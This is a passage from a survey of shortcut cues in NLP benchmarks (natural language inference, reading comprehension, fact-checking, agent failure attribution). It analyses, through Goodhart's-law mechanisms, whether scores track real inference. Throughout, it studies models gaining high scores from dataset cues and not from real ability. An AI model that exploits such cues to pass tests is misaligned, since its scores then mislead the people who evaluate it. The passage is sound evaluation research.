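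In *Shortcutted Commonsense* (2021), Branco, Branco and colleagues trained several models on the mirrored data. RoBERTa-large averaged 81.5 percent over five runs, slightly above the 79.8 percent for untrained people. Its best run scored 83.1 percent. Without the claim it scored exactly 50 percent, as the mirroring guarantees, but without the reason it still scored 78.5 percent, which the researchers take as a strong sign of a shortcut.

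It could also mean that the reason is often redundant. Someone who knows only that the claim is "Google is a harmful monopoly" can see that it fits better with the warrant that search engines redirect to Google than with the warrant that they don't. But a much cruder rule gives the same answer: choose the warrant with "not" if the claim contains "not", and otherwise choose the one without it. This rule is right for both the original Google example and its mirrored copy. In general, negating the claim and swapping the warrants doesn't change how reliable such a rule is. Mirroring therefore removes cues in the warrants alone, but not cues that depend on the claim and warrant together.

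Branco and colleagues looked for word cues with Niven and Kao's method and found none strong enough to explain the scores. The search could hardly have found any in the mirrored ARCT, because productivity depends only on the warrants and the mirroring fixes it at 50 percent for every word. It therefore remains unclear how much of RoBERTa's score of 81.5 percent comes from following the arguments.

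### Stories and reading comprehension

The task in the Story Cloze Test is to choose the right ending to a four-sentence story from two options. As with SNLI, people wrote the text on request, in this case one ending that fit the story and one that was wrong. Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017) found that people write differently when they are trying to write a wrong ending. A linear classifier that used only the style of the endings, without the story, chose correctly 72.4 percent of the time. Combining it with a language model that used the story raised accuracy to 75.2 percent, the best result at the time.

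COPA, a test that asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event, has a similar problem. *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, by Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues, reports superficial cues in COPA's answers and evidence that BERT used them. The researchers extended the dataset to balance the cues.

In reading comprehension, a system answers questions about a passage. Kaushik and Lipton (2018) removed either the question or the passage from several popular datasets and found that models often still did well. Branco and colleagues note that models also often did well when each passage was paired with a random question. But Kaushik and Lipton judged SQuAD, a large set of questions about Wikipedia passages, to be better constructed than most. Sewon Min and colleagues (2019) found that systems could often use a single passage to answer questions meant to require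 combining facts from several.

SQuAD did relatively well when researchers removed parts of the input, but its models did poorly when Jia and Liang (2017) appended a distracting sentence to each passage. The sentence resembled the question but did not answer it, and they checked that it would not mislead people. The average F1 score of sixteen published models fell from 75 to 36 percent. The models had apparently learned to look for a sentence that resembled the question. In SQuAD's own passages, such a sentence usually does contain the answer, so models could score well on the standard test set this way. HANS exposed the same weakness in NLI models.

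### Multiple-choice questions without the question

Branco and colleagues also trained models on three multiple-choice benchmarks with only the answer options as input. In PIQA, the task is to choose which of two methods achieves a practical goal. ARC contains school science questions, and CommonsenseQA contains questions about everyday knowledge. The second model in the table, COMET(BART), was also trained on a database of commonsense facts.

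| Benchmark | Guessing (%) | RoBERTa-large, full input (%) | RoBERTa-large, options only (%) | COMET(BART), full input (%) | COMET(BART), options only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 50 | 79.5 | 73.5 | 79.4 | 72.4 |
| ARC (challenge set) | 25 | 43.5 | 24.5 | 42.2 | 34.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 73.8 | 21.8 | 72.7 | 18.4 |

The models needed the question for CommonsenseQA but hardly at all for PIQA. One PIQA solution that Branco and colleagues give as an example, "Coffee filters are a cheap and effective method to filter water when outdoors", reveals most of the goal. This casts doubt on their argument that the two solutions should be about equally likely without a goal. Some of the 73.5 percent may therefore come from models inferring the goal from the solutions and applying real knowledge about the physical world.

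ARC shows how much a clean result depends on the model. It would have passed if RoBERTa had been the only model tested, but COMET(BART) beat guessing by nine points. CommonsenseQA passed with both models, although Geva and colleagues found strong writer effects in it.

Large language models can often choose the right answer without seeing the question, even when they have not been trained on the benchmark. Balepur and colleagues (2024) gave four models only the options from three multiple-choice datasets, including ARC. The models beat the majority-class baseline in 11 of 12 model-dataset pairs, by up to 33 percentage points. Memorization did not seem to fully explain this, and the models could sometimes infer the likely question. Balepur and colleagues (2025) found similar attempts to reconstruct the question in the written reasoning of newer models. Chandak and colleagues (2025) also found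 that models could answer many questions in popular benchmarks from the options alone, and recommended having models write their own answers instead.

Inferring the question from the options takes some skill, so these scores do not necessarily come from a crude cue like the word "not". But a benchmark of science knowledge should measure whether a model can answer the question, and a model that works backwards from the options can score well even if it cannot.

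### Fact-checking and missing evidence

Fact verification is a task similar to NLI, in which a system receives a claim and evidence and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient to settle it. In 2019, Schuster and colleagues showed that on FEVER, the best-known fact-verification dataset, classifiers given only the claim performed competitively with models that were also given the evidence.

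In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) looked for cues in the evidence instead. A dataset's developers must pair each claim labeled "not enough information" with evidence that doesn't settle it. They might use an empty placeholder, a passage on another subject, or a passage on the right subject that leaves out the decisive fact. The label is correct for all three, but a system can recognize the first two without judging whether the evidence is sufficient.

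Qiu and colleagues made five versions of SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, that differed only in this choice. They trained a DeBERTa model on each version and tested each one on 54 examples that people had checked. All 54 had related but insufficient evidence, so the right answer was always "not enough information".

| Evidence in the "not enough information" training examples | Test examples recognized (%) |
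|---|---|
| Placeholder | 0 |
| Sentences from predictable positions in a document | 0 |
| Unrelated passage | 22 |
| Cited document, but not the decisive sentences | 68 |
| Passage that shares many words with the claim | 69 |
| Mixture of all five | 92 |

The model trained on placeholders had a perfect F1 score for this label when the test examples also used placeholders. Two other models showed the same pattern. The setup was designed to produce an extreme result, because the label always appeared with the same marker in training, so the model never learned to apply it to anything else. The result for unrelated passages is more informative, since a developer might well choose passages that way. That model misclassified most of the related but insufficient passages as support.

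Training on the placeholder version also damaged a model that had been able to do the task. The language model Qwen2.5-7B recognized 96 percent of the 54 examples before this training, partly because it used the label too often, and about 1 percent afterward. A claim-only baseline would not have revealed the problem, because the claims were the same in every version.

### Finding the error in an agent's transcript

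Some of the newest benchmarks test whether a language model can find mistakes in the work of AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps. The model reads a transcript of a failed attempt and must name the step that caused the failure. In principle, this requires comparing steps. For example, an agent might write that it is ready to put a book away when an earlier step shows it never found the book.

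*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) reports that a model can often name the step without making such a comparison. One of the three benchmarks it examines, Who&When Pro, contains transcripts in which the developers inserted an error. In 310 of the 311 transcripts from one agent, ALFAgent, the written reasoning stopped right after the inserted error, so a rule that picks the last step with any reasoning is right 99.7 percent of the time. A word-based classifier that scored each step separately found all 311 errors. It also found 95 percent of the errors for another agent, even though that agent's reasoning almost always continued to the end. GPT-4.1 found 58.8 percent of the ALFAgent errors when it read the whole transcripts.

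Xu and Gao then tested whether models use the stopping point by adding plausible reasoning after the error. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had not trained on the benchmark, lost 4 and 9 points. Models trained on ALFAgent's labels, which had scored at least 99.7 percent, lost between 31 and 99 points. All the models could have used the cue, but only those trained on the benchmark depended on it. Xu and Gao acknowledge that the classifier may instead have succeeded because some of the faulty steps state the mistake plainly enough for a careful reader to spot it.

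The other two benchmarks had different problems. On AFTraj, a classifier that read one step at a time and GPT-4.1 each got 82 of 163 failures right. The classifier was better on inserted errors (66 percent against 48) but much worse on mistakes that agents had made on their own (20 percent against 55), so the tie depended on the test's mix of the two. On Aegis, which asks which of several agents were at fault, blaming all of them got nearly the same F1 score as GPT-4.1, 49.2 against 50.0 percent. The scoring method caused this near tie, since GPT-4.1 scored 20.7 percent and blaming everyone scored 1.5 percent when only a completely correct list counted.

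In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026), the main cue was the position of the labelled step. On three sets of failed customer-service transcripts, always choosing the last step matched the label 67, 88 and 96 percent of the time, more often than any method the researchers tested. Most of these agents had given up. In a larger sample, only 66 of 596 failures contained an action after which success was impossible. For the rest, the label by convention marked the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end. On failures with a verifiable decisive step, choosing the last step did little better than chance.

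Naagarajan and Streif built this collection and deliberately included many failures by giving up, so the highest figures don't apply to the field as a whole. On part of an older benchmark, Who&When, the best simple rule, naming the first step, was right 16 percent of the time. Published systems scored between 12.5 and 51.6 percent on the same transcripts.

ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution to a mathematics problem, largely passed. Rules based on position did only slightly better than random guessing, and six of the methods tested on it clearly outperformed those rules, so position cannot be the main source of those six scores. The audit did not check whether the wording of a single step reveals the error, as it does in Who&When Pro.

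## Whether higher scores went with better inference across models

A benchmark can still rank models correctly even if cues inflate every score. Suppose the label can be guessed from cues on half of the test pairs, and two models each get 90 percent of those right. On the other half, where only inference helps, one model scores 60 percent and the other 80. Their totals are 75 and 85 percent, so the model better at inference comes first. But if the weaker model scored 100 percent on the first half and the stronger one 70, the totals would be 80 and 75, and the order would reverse.

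A hypothesis-only baseline cannot distinguish these cases, because it measures the cues in a dataset, not how much each model uses them. The difference matters because researchers used benchmarks largely to compare methods. Testing whether higher scores went with better inference requires scoring several models on both the benchmark and examples where the cues don't help.

### Gains on the Hard subsets

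Gururangan and colleagues tested three models on the Hard subsets, the pairs that fastText got wrong without the premise. DIIN scored highest, ESIM second and DAM lowest on SNLI and both MultiNLI tests, and the order was the same on all three Hard subsets. The table shows DIIN's lead over DAM in percentage points.

| Test set | All pairs | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 1.8 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
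| MultiNLI matched | 5.0 | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| MultiNLI mismatched | 4.4 | 1.1 | 8.2 |

DIIN's lead was largest on the Hard pairs, as one would expect if it was better at inference and both models used the cues about equally. But there was less room for improvement on the Easy pairs, because DAM already got 85 to 92 percent of them right. On SNLI, DIIN made 13 percent fewer errors than DAM on the Easy pairs and 11 percent fewer on the Hard ones, so by that measure its advantage was no greater on the latter. On the mismatched set, it made 8 percent fewer errors on the Easy pairs and 19 percent fewer on the Hard ones.

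Three models are too few to prove much, because two unrelated tests would rank them in the same order one time in six. The three comparisons also use the same three designs, so they are not independent. Some agreement between the full and Hard scores is automatic, since the Hard pairs make up between a third and almost half of each full test.

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, trained 19 later models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters on standard datasets. The model that did best on MultiNLI's Hard pairs scored 88.4 percent on them and 91.5 percent overall, compared with 64.1 and 77.0 percent for DIIN. The comparison is approximate because the later study used the development set and the earlier one used the test set. A little under half of the pairs are Hard, so they account for roughly three quarters of the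 improvement in the overall score. The same is true of SNLI, where the best Hard score rose from 72.7 to 85.5 percent.

This is better evidence of real progress than the order of three models, since a model that improved only by learning fastText's cues more thoroughly would have lost accuracy on the Hard pairs. But a model could also improve on the Hard pairs by making better use of cues that depend on both sentences, such as word overlap.

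### MultiNLI accuracy and HANS

HANS tests for that possibility. A model that relies entirely on word overlap scores 50 percent on HANS, however well it does on MultiNLI. In *Generalization in NLI*, Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021) trained ten models of different sizes on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS. They did this twice, once with a standard training program and once with their own.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | MultiNLI, standard program (%) | HANS, standard program (%) | MultiNLI, own program (%) | HANS, own program (%) |
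|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4 | 64.5 | 50.0 | 67.4 | 50.0 |
| BERT-mini | 11 | 72.3 | 51.0 | 76.3 | 52.3 |
| BERT-small | 29 | 76.5 | 50.4 | 78.4 | 51.1 |
| BERT-medium | 42 | 79.6 | 51.0 | 80.0 | 52.0 |
| ALBERT-base | 11 | 83.1 | 66.6 | 84.2 | 69.2 |
| BERT-base | 110 | 83.7 | 54.0 | 84.0 | 69.0 |
| ALBERT-large | 17 | 85.1 | 70.6 | 85.5 | 70.5 |
| BERT-large | 340 | 85.9 | 72.0 | 86.5 | 77.8 |
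| RoBERTa-base | 125 | 87.5 | 73.1 | 87.5 | 77.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 | 90.3 | 80.0 | 90.0 | 82.1 |

Over the whole range, higher MultiNLI scores went with higher HANS scores, but the relation was not linear. From BERT-tiny to BERT-medium, MultiNLI accuracy rose by 15 points while HANS accuracy stayed at chance. Above about 83 percent on MultiNLI, a few more points went with large gains on HANS. An improvement from 65 to 80 percent on MultiNLI therefore did not mean that a model was getting better at the constructions in HANS.

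Small differences in MultiNLI accuracy also predicted HANS accuracy poorly. With one program, BERT-base scored 83.7 percent on MultiNLI and 54 percent on HANS; with the other, it scored 84.0 and 69 percent. With the standard program, ALBERT-base scored slightly lower than BERT-base on MultiNLI but almost 13 points higher on HANS. Bhargava and colleagues also tried adapters, small modules that are trained while the rest of the network stays fixed. RoBERTa-base with adapters scored 86.3 percent on MultiNLI but only 57.2 percent on HANS.

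In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) investigated why larger and better pretrained models improved on HANS. They counted 727 non-entailed pairs in MultiNLI's training data whose hypotheses contained only words from the premise. (The HANS study had counted 261, presumably by a stricter rule.) When they removed the non-entailed pairs with the most word overlap from the training data, most of the pretrained models fell back to near chance on HANS. Removing the same number of pairs at random had no such effect. The better models evidently still needed counterexamples, but learned more from the few they had.

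This learning was slow and barely affected the benchmark score. BERT-base stopped improving on MultiNLI after about three passes through the training data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. A developer who stopped training when the MultiNLI score levelled off would have had a model that relied more on word overlap than one trained for longer.

Tu and colleagues found no comparable improvement on a related task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. They tested models trained on Quora Question Pairs (QQP) on PAWS, a dataset in which the two questions share nearly all their words but often differ in meaning ("Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?"). Accuracy on QQP rose from 83.0 percent for a network without pretraining to 91.5 percent for RoBERTa-base, but accuracy on PAWS rose only from 40.6 to 42.6 percent.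 Tu and colleagues suggest that the 247 counterexamples to the overlap shortcut in QQP are too few for the longer and more varied sentences in PAWS.

By 2023, the best scores in Gupta and colleagues' study were 98.9 percent on HANS's lexical overlap examples, 71.2 percent on the constituent examples and 70.3 percent on the subsequence examples. They also give 98.9 percent as the best score on HANS as a whole, but this must be a mistake, because the three parts are the same size and the best scores on them average only 80.1 percent. That average is close to the 80 to 82 percent for RoBERTa-large in the table above. If a model scores 80 percent overall and gets nearly all of the examples that support the heuristics right, it gets about 60 percent of the misleading ones right.

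### How strong and how general the relation is

More recently, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, studied seven OPT and OLMo2 models of up to 32 billion parameters. They trained each model on just 128 examples from SNLI or MultiNLI, with two labels instead of three, then tested it on seven other datasets, including HANS and Adversarial NLI (ANLI), whose writers tried to fool a model.

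None of these three studies reports a correlation between benchmark accuracy and challenge-set accuracy, so the correlations below are calculated from their published scores. A correlation of 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means there is no linear relation.

| Study | Models | Benchmark | Challenge set | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues | 6 | MultiNLI | HANS | 0.88 |
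| Bhargava and colleagues, standard program | 10 | MultiNLI | HANS | 0.82 |
| Bhargava and colleagues, own program | 10 | MultiNLI | HANS | 0.89 |
| Boglioni and colleagues | 7 | MultiNLI | HANS | 0.75 |
| Boglioni and colleagues | 7 | SNLI | HANS | 0.12 |
| Tu and colleagues | 6 | QQP | PAWS | −0.03 |

The relation between MultiNLI and HANS thus appears in three studies, but the samples are small. With six models, a correlation of 0.88 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.25 to 0.99. Even that assumes the models are an independent sample, but most of them are variants of BERT, and the first two studies have several models in common.

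The low figure for SNLI comes mostly from differences between the two families. The smallest OPT model scored 94.2 percent on SNLI and 51.4 percent on HANS. The smallest OLMo2 model scored lower on SNLI, at 90.6 percent, but higher on HANS, at 61.8 percent. The OPT model also scored higher on SciTail, a dataset made from science questions, with 74.1 percent against 56.9. A researcher could not have determined which model was better at inference from SNLI or any other single test.

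Boglioni and colleagues also examined what remains after accounting for the benchmark score. At a series of points during training, they measured each model's accuracy on the training benchmark and on the other datasets, and fitted a curve *f* that predicts accuracy on a dataset *d* from accuracy on the benchmark. The residual is

e(d) = accuracy on d − f(accuracy on the benchmark)

A positive residual means that the model did better on *d* than its benchmark score predicts. If a single ability to infer explained these surpluses, the residuals would be positively correlated across datasets. There was no consistent pattern. The residuals on two datasets could have a strong positive correlation in one model and a negative one in another, and larger models were no more consistent. With so little training data, some of this inconsistency may be noise, but it is a reason to doubt that good results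 on HANS alone indicate good inference in general.

Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, compared how models with equal benchmark accuracy performed on other datasets. In their NLI experiments with five sizes of BERT, larger models did better on other datasets, but on average only by about as much as their higher benchmark scores predicted. Pretraining on more text brought an additional gain. These results support using benchmark scores to predict which model will do better elsewhere. However, the hypotheses in MultiNLI and SNLI were written in the same way, so similar cues may help a model trained on one and tested on the other.

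### Agreement between question-answering benchmarks

The largest study of rankings concerns question answering, not NLI. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, compared 20 methods on 32 benchmarks. They trained and tested each method on each benchmark separately, then measured how similarly two benchmarks ranked the methods with Kendall's tau:

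τ = (pairs of methods in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Among six benchmarks with questions written by people, the rank correlation between benchmarks (Kendall's τ) ranged from 0.69 to 0.94. Even at the lowest value, about 85 percent of the 190 possible pairs of the twenty methods ranked in the same order on both benchmarks. The benchmarks had different sources, and some required arithmetic or combining several facts. The methods had therefore not merely adapted to the quirks of SQuAD, the benchmark on which their developers had originally tested all of them.

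But agreement between benchmarks does not establish that they measure understanding, because two benchmarks can agree by rewarding the same shortcut. Liu and colleagues built artificial benchmarks that contained no natural language and also ranked the methods much as SQuAD did. They matched SQuAD's ranking only if they rewarded something that helps on the ordinary benchmarks, such as matching words between question and passage. The bAbI tasks, short artificial exercises in skills such as counting and tracking facts, ranked the methods differently.

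Filtering can disturb a benchmark's ranking of models, as it did with ReCoRD, a fill-in-the-blank benchmark. Its developers removed every example that one strong model of the time answered correctly. ReCoRD's ranking agreed closely with SQuAD's among methods stronger than that model, but poorly among weaker ones. The same problem could affect Hard subsets and ANLI, whose developers also selected examples that a classifier got wrong, so a disagreement between their rankings and the full benchmark's does not always mean the full benchmark is flawed.

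### Language models that did not train on the benchmark

A large language model can attempt NLI from an instruction alone, or after a few worked examples in its prompt. In SNLI, a hypothesis containing "nobody" is almost certain to be labelled a contradiction, but a model cannot have learned how reliable that cue is unless its training data included SNLI's labelled pairs. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI can still score 67 percent or more, but that figure no longer shows how much of the language model's score could come from cues specific to the dataset. More general associations, such as the one between "not" and denial, may still help the language model.

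Liu and colleagues tested whether models that had not learned a dataset's cues were better at inference than trained models with the same benchmark accuracy. They used BERT and an early version of GPT-3, without giving either any labelled examples. On other datasets, these models' average accuracy was no higher than that of the trained models, and sometimes lower.

Madaan and colleagues tested six base models, which had no further training after pretraining. Three were Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and three were Mistral models. All six did poorly on SNLI, MultiNLI, HANS and ANLI without worked examples in the prompt. Adding one example improved their scores greatly, but adding more than three or four helped little. Larger models in each family did clearly better on all four tests, and the best ones approached 80 to 90 percent on some of them. None exceeded 70 percent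 on ANLI's third round, although the larger models far outperformed a BERT model trained for the task.

Among these models, the larger ones therefore mostly scored higher on both MultiNLI and HANS. But the worked examples came from the benchmarks, and HANS has only 30 templates, so an example could show a model the kind of sentence it would be tested on.

The labels themselves partly limited accuracy on MultiNLI. Madaan and colleagues read 40 of the largest Llama model's errors and found some ambiguity in every one. They also tested models on a deliberately difficult selection of MultiNLI examples that 100 people had labeled. Replacing the original labels with the majority's choice changed 32 percent of them. The largest Llama model's accuracy rose from 64.0 to 69.7 percent, while one Mistral model's fell from 54.0 to 51.5 percent. A difference of a few points between strong models may therefore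 depend on whose judgment is treated as correct.

Test examples in the pretraining data could also raise scores, because a model that has memorized the labels needs neither inference nor cues. Madaan and colleagues looked for eight-token sequences that the benchmarks shared with the pretraining data and estimated how much the overlap raised accuracy. They found almost no effect and concluded that contamination did not explain high scores. However, they could check only two models they had trained themselves, not the six with the published scores. The smaller of the two never did better than chance on SNLI, MultiNLI or HANS, so it had no high scores on those benchmarks for contamination to explain. Matching sequences also often come from the premises, which are public texts, so a match cannot show whether the labels were in the pretraining data too.

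Some models were deliberately trained on benchmark labels. Flan-T5, a model trained to follow instructions, learned from a collection that Gupta and colleagues say includes the training sets of nearly all the benchmarks they used it on. When such a model is tested with an instruction alone, its score still comes from a model trained on the benchmark.

### Answers from prior belief

A language model can also ignore the premise for a reason unrelated to how people wrote the dataset. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, studied LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B. They first asked each model, without giving it a premise, whether a hypothesis was true, false or unknown. Then they changed the original premise so that it no longer supported the hypothesis. For example, "George Bush resided in Texas" does not entail "George Bush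 is a politician from Texas".

The models were about twice as likely to wrongly answer "entailment" if they had judged the hypothesis true (1.9 times for LLaMA, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM). About a tenth of the new premises did entail the hypothesis by accident, but that is too few to explain the whole difference. McKenna and colleagues call this tendency attestation bias because the models favour statements that their training text probably attested.

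They then divided a dataset of one-way entailments into pairs where the model's prior belief suggested the right answer and pairs where it suggested the wrong one. In one pair, "Geysers are common to New Zealand" entails "Geysers are found in New Zealand", but not the reverse. In the table, a score of 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect. In the last two columns, labels such as "location X" replace the names.

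| Model | Belief right | Belief wrong | Belief right, names replaced | Belief wrong, names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 52.1 | 34.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 67.1 | 18.8 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 58.1 | 46.6 |

GPT-3.5 scored higher than PaLM when belief matched the right answer and far lower when it didn't. A benchmark in which most entailed hypotheses are well-known facts would therefore rank GPT-3.5 higher, even though PaLM made better use of the premises. Replacing the names narrowed every model's gap between the two cases, which suggests that remembered facts caused much of it. The effect also varied with the dataset. On pairs from the first RTE challenge, PaLM's score fell only from 87.1 to 83.4.

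*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) points out that attestation bias resembles the hypothesis-only effect but comes from pretraining, not from a dataset's artifacts. Removing every annotation artifact from a test would not prevent it. It is probably weaker on SNLI, because pretraining text can hardly establish whether an unnamed man in a photograph is playing a guitar.

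Overall accuracy can hide biases in newer models. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tested models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, Gemma 4 and DeepSeek-R1 families on yes-or-no questions about whether an inference is valid. Most were biased towards one answer regardless of the question, and their overall accuracy did not reveal this. The bias tended to shrink with model size in Qwen 3 (rank correlation −0.89) and, less clearly, in Gemma 3 (−0.60) and Gemma 4 (−0.40), but it tended to grow in DeepSeek-R1 (0.50). The paper recommends reporting a stricter measure that such a bias cannot inflate.

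Chomphooyod and colleagues state that all models can now reach an F1 score of 95 on the existing NLI benchmarks. That is higher than any three-label result for SNLI or MultiNLI above, and higher than the rate at which individual SNLI annotators agreed with the gold label. On their own dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, 17 models scored 12 to 13 percent lower on average on the difficult part than on the normal part. This drop cannot be attributed to lost cues alone, because the difficult part also requires more knowledge of the region.

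The published results also do not cover the strongest models of 2026. The largest model in Madaan and colleagues' study dates from 2024, and the largest in Boglioni and colleagues' has 32 billion parameters. Low scores on ANLI or HANS in these studies are therefore not evidence that the best current models would fail the same tests.

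## Whether the flaw was there from the start or came from optimization

Across models, higher MultiNLI scores were only loosely associated with better results on HANS, and hardly at all among the weakest models. The scores may have been poor evidence of inference from the start. Or they may have been good evidence until researchers began competing for higher ones, which would be an instance of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's better-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

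### Four Goodhart mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a case where "optimization causes a collapse of the statistical relationship" between a goal and its proxy. It distinguishes four mechanisms, which Garrabrant had proposed in 2017. In the table, G is the goal and M is the proxy measure.

| Mechanism | What happens | Simple model |
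|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest M also chooses favourable noise | M = G + noise |
| Extremal | M tracks G in the usual range but not at extreme values | G = M + x up to a threshold, G = M + y above it |
| Causal | Someone raises M by a route that does not pass through G | Set M directly, and G stays the same |
| Adversarial | Other people exploit the choice of M for their own goals | M = G + X, and others arrange for a high X where it suits them |

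If NLI scores never tracked the ability to infer, competition for higher scores cannot have destroyed the connection, so the failure was not a Goodhart effect in the sense of a relation that collapses under optimization.

For NLI, the goal G is the ability to infer and the measure M is test accuracy. Accuracy depends on both inference and how well a model uses cues. Manheim and Garrabrant discuss measures like this, which rise with both the goal and some other factor. If the other factor varies like noise, the effect is regressional, and the top-scoring model is probably better than average at both inference and using cues.

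An online post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that this is not a Goodhart effect. Height is an imperfect guide to basketball ability, but if seven-foot players are still better on average than players who are six foot three, height has not become a worse guide among tall players. The objection seems right for NLI, because a measure that was imperfect at release and stayed equally imperfect has not collapsed.

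How much selection weakens a proxy depends on how extreme its errors can be. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study the correlation between the goal G and the proxy M among only the top scorers. If the error, the difference between M and G, is normally distributed, this correlation approaches zero very slowly as selection becomes stricter. If very large errors are common enough, the correlation can become negative, so that pushing M higher makes G worse. Cues in the hypotheses cannot have such a large effect, because the best hypothesis-only classifiers reach only about 72 percent accuracy on SNLI.

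The extremal mechanism predicts that accuracy tracked inference at modest scores and stopped doing so at high ones. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between regressional and extremal effects to that between interpolation and extrapolation. The ten models that Bhargava and colleagues tested show the opposite of the predicted pattern. With the standard training program, each extra point on MultiNLI came with about 0.05 extra points on HANS among the four weakest models and about 2.6 among the six strongest. The weak models may have made progress on easier kinds of inference, which HANS cannot detect, but the relation between the two scores still did not weaken among the strongest models.

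The causal mechanism is the closest match. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples, students' scores on two tests are correlated, and a teacher then trains general test-taking skills. Scores may rise, but the correlation is likely to fall. Training a network on SNLI's labelled pairs is a similar intervention. It adjusts the network in whatever way improves accuracy, which can include linking "nobody" to contradiction without any inference. Clark and colleagues' planted cue had this effect on a small scale, raising accuracy where the cue held and lowering it where the cue was random.

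However, this kind of optimization happens within a single training run, and the classifier that Bowman and colleagues published with SNLI in 2015 had already been through one. If ordinary training counts as the optimization in Goodhart's law, the effect was already in the first published scores, and there was no earlier period when trained systems' scores were sound.

An adversarial effect requires people with other goals. The crowdworkers come closest, since they had little reason to look for unusual contradictions, but they shaped the data before there were any scores to compete for. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) mention in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that Baidu cheated on the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet to support its marketing, but the studies of NLI describe no comparable case.

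### Three claims and their evidence

Calling the history of NLI a Goodhart effect of competition, acting on cues in the data, involves three claims:

- The cues were in the data at release.
- Among the systems then in use, benchmark scores tracked the ability to infer.
- Selecting models for their scores weakened that relation.

The evidence is conclusive that SNLI and MultiNLI contained cues when they were released. The cues are in the sentences the workers wrote, and no later change in models could have put them there. Naive Bayes, which is much older than either dataset, is enough to detect the cues in SNLI, so anyone could have discovered the problem in 2015.

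It is much less certain whether scores tracked inference in the early years. The three models that Gururangan and colleagues tested ranked in the same order on the Hard pairs as on the full test sets. But the models that preceded BERT all scored near zero on the misleading HANS examples, and the one with the lowest MultiNLI score did slightly better than the rest. Early scores may have reflected some abilities, such as recognizing that a guitar is an instrument, but not others, such as keeping track of who did what to whom.

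A more direct test would be to rebuild the 2015 and 2016 systems and run them on pairs with edited premises. Rodrigues and colleagues did something similar for the argument task.

A strong correlation with another inference test would not settle the question either. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ranked 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They reasoned that benchmarks for the same ability should rank models more similarly than benchmarks for different abilities. For capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, the rankings often agreed as closely between abilities as within one. Accuracy on BBQ, a social-bias benchmark, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks.

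The correlation between MultiNLI and HANS may therefore exist partly because larger and better-trained models do better at almost everything. To establish that MultiNLI measured inference in particular, researchers would have to show that its scores correlate more strongly with those on other inference tests than with those on, say, sentiment tests. The cross-model studies of NLI did not make that comparison.

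If selecting models for their scores had weakened the relation between score and inference, accuracy on the Hard pairs should have stalled or fallen while total accuracy rose. Instead, the best accuracy on MultiNLI's Hard pairs rose along with total accuracy between the 2018 and 2023 studies. But later models also had more pretraining, which could have improved inference enough to outweigh some harm from selection. Scores on HANS varied widely among 100 runs of BERT, but this is not evidence of such harm, because nobody had selected among those runs.

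Bean and colleagues describe another way that competition can weaken a benchmark. Researchers keep the methods that raise the score, so over the years the methods come to suit that benchmark's questions. Testing the models on new pairs written under the same instructions would reveal this as a drop in accuracy, but it would not reveal reliance on cues.

### Two models with the same score

An invented example shows when selection for score favours cues. Suppose a cue in the hypothesis points to the right label on 67 percent of items, about the figure for SNLI. Model A always follows the cue, so it scores 67 percent. Model B ignores cues, infers the right answer on half of the items and guesses among the three labels on the rest. It also scores about 67 percent (0.5 + 0.5 × ⅓).

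Model A scores 0 percent on the items where the cue misleads, while model B still scores about 67 percent, assuming these items are no harder than the others.

Suppose developers try to improve on B in two ways. Model C infers no better than B, but follows the cue where B would guess. Like B, model D ignores cues, but it infers the right answer on three quarters of the items.

| Model | Items it can infer (%) | On the rest | Score, all items (%) | Score where the cue misleads (%) |
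|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | Follows the cue | 67 | 0 |
| B | 50 | Guesses | 67 | 67 |
| C | 50 | Follows the cue | 84 | 50 |
| D | 75 | Guesses | 83 | 83 |

C beats B by 17 points without being any better at inference, and it does worse than B where the cue is misleading. C also scores slightly higher than D, which is much better at inference, so a developer who chose by score would keep C.

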